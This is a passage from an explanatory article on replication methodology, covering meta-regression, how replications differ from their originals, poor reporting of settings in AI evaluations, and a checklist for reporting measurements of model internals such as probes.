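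The third pair of studies tested whether asking people to judge one headline's accuracy makes them more careful about sharing news on COVID-19. The outcome was the effect on sharing true headlines minus the effect on sharing false ones. Differences between the samples explained almost none of the gap between the two studies on this outcome. But when Jin and colleagues analysed true and false headlines separately, the same differences explained roughly half of each gap, and these contributions cancelled out when one effect was subtracted from the other. These estimates weren't statistically significant, so they are only suggestive.

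Correcting for a measured difference can also widen the gap between two studies' results. In one simulation, extra reading helps students who have studied calculus much more than those who haven't. Everyone in the original sample has studied it, but only about half of the replication sample has, mostly the older students. The original students are younger, so matching on age gives more weight to young students in the replication, few of whom know calculus. This makes the samples differ more in calculus background, which widens the gap.

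Measured differences may indicate how large the unmeasured ones are likely to be. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies at 65 sites from two large replication projects. Adjusting for participants' characteristics didn't reliably make the sites' results more similar. But when they divided the measured and unmeasured shifts by suitable standard deviations, the unmeasured shift was usually smaller. They used this pattern to predict results at a new site, with ranges that were reliable and much narrower than worst-case bounds.

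They limit this finding to careful replications in which many small, unintended differences accumulate. It might apply to two teams that try to collect the same kind of prompts, but it is not evidence that a deliberate change, such as a new estimator, will have a small effect.

### When there are many studies

Meta-regression uses the differences among many published studies to estimate the effect of each factor. It doesn't need data on individuals, and it treats each study's result as one data point. For the three factors in the running example, the model without interactions is:

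result = *b* + *eE* + *lL* + *pP* + error

*E*, *L* and *P* are 1 if a study used the new estimator, layer or precision, respectively, and 0 if it used the old one. We need at least four studies to estimate the four unknowns (*b*, *e*, *l* and *p*), and with only four we can't estimate the error. The error can be large, because published studies also differ in ways that the equation leaves out. Jin and colleagues therefore say meta-regression is feasible only once there are many studies of nearly the same phenomenon.

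The factors must also vary separately. If 50 teams copied all of study A's settings and 50 copied all of study B's, *E*, *L* and *P* would equal one another in every study. We could estimate *e* + *l* + *p* very precisely, but we could not estimate *p* alone.

Partial confounding also makes estimates less precise. If two factors have a correlation of 0.9 across studies, the variance of each estimated effect is 1 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3 times what it would be with uncorrelated factors. The analysis then needs about five times as many studies for the same precision. Correlations like this are plausible for probes, because a team's GPU affects which number formats and batch sizes it can use. Teams also choose their own settings. If teams that can run fp32 also tune their probes more carefully, and their papers don't report the tuning, meta-regression will attribute the benefit of tuning to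 fp32.

### What papers leave out

Psychology replications usually differ from the original study in several ways at once. *The Design of Current Replication Studies* (Hoffmann, Twardawski and colleagues, 2025) compared 72 replications with their originals on eight characteristics.

| Characteristic | Enough information to compare | Same as the original, where known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical effect tested | 98.6% | 87.3% |
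| Outcome measure | 97.9% | 92.2% |
| Treatment | 97.2% | 74.8% |
| Country | 59.7% | 48.8% |
| Setting | 54.2% | 70.9% |
| Population | 52.8% | 35.5% |
| Recruitment | 27.8% | 42.5% |
| Year | 100% | 0% |

On average, 2.5 of the eight characteristics matched, 3.3 differed, and 2.2 lacked enough information to compare. Every replication had several characteristics that either differed or went unreported, and most of the differences were unintended. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that researchers can study such variations "only as a compound".

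A single label such as "direct replication" hides most of this. In *Replication Studies*, Liang, Marriott and Purchase (2026) instead rate a replication on eight dimensions: stimuli, task, procedure, interface, environment, data, participants and analysis. Each is *identical* if it allows a direct comparison with the original, *similar* if it has changed but plays a comparable role, and *different* if no meaningful comparison is possible. The participants dimension does not apply to computational studies without participants.

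A scale for rating how replications differ from their original studies produced 44 distinct combinations of ratings when applied to 86 replications in data visualisation research. In the most common combination, everything except the task had changed. Of the 26 replications with this combination, nine agreed with the original, eleven partly agreed and six disagreed. The ratings show where two studies differ, but not how much each difference matters.

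A version for probes would need separate entries for layer, estimator and precision, and a rating for "not reported", because missing information is common in AI research. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a basic rerun. Temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was missing from 93.9%. For results that both the developer and an outside group had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outside groups supplied 16.6% on average. These figures are for benchmark scores, but someone replicating a measurement of a model's internals faces the same problem.

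A paper that reports a measurement of a model's internals should therefore include:

- the exact model version, and the number formats of both the weights and the arithmetic
- the point in the computation where the code reads or changes activations
- the full prompts, token positions and division into training and test data
- the estimator and its hyperparameters, including the values that the team tried and rejected
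- the strength of any intervention, with the result before and after it
- the GPU, batch size, software versions and random seeds
- the score for each example, and the noise floor
- the code that produced the published numbers

Even the location where activations are read can change the result. Jacopin's earlier code read them from the wrong side of an MLP block, and three rhyme features appeared active at the last token of the prompt. When read from the correct side, all three were exactly zero.

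The original team can also show how much its conclusion depends on its analysis choices, which matters most when nobody else can run the model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes that anyone making a claim about a circuit list the analysis choices a competent researcher could defend, run the combinations, and report what share support the most common conclusion. That share depends on which choices the team lists, but readers can see the list and judge it.

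### Wording the conclusion

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reconstructed an earlier test that ranks methods of explaining a model by how well they help another language model predict the first model's answers. The paper reports that the broad ranking held up, but because the models and some of the datasets had changed, it does not interpret shifts in the rank of individual methods.

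For the running example, this sentence claims too much: "Study B shows that using bf16 lowers the probe's AUROC by 0.06."

A correct version would be "Study B's AUROC was 0.06 lower than study A's, but the studies differed in estimator, layer and precision, so this comparison does not measure the effect of bf16." Researchers who have evidence for the limits used earlier can add: "If precision changes the AUROC by at most 0.01 and the layer by at most 0.03, and noise and interactions are negligible, changing the estimator lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.10."
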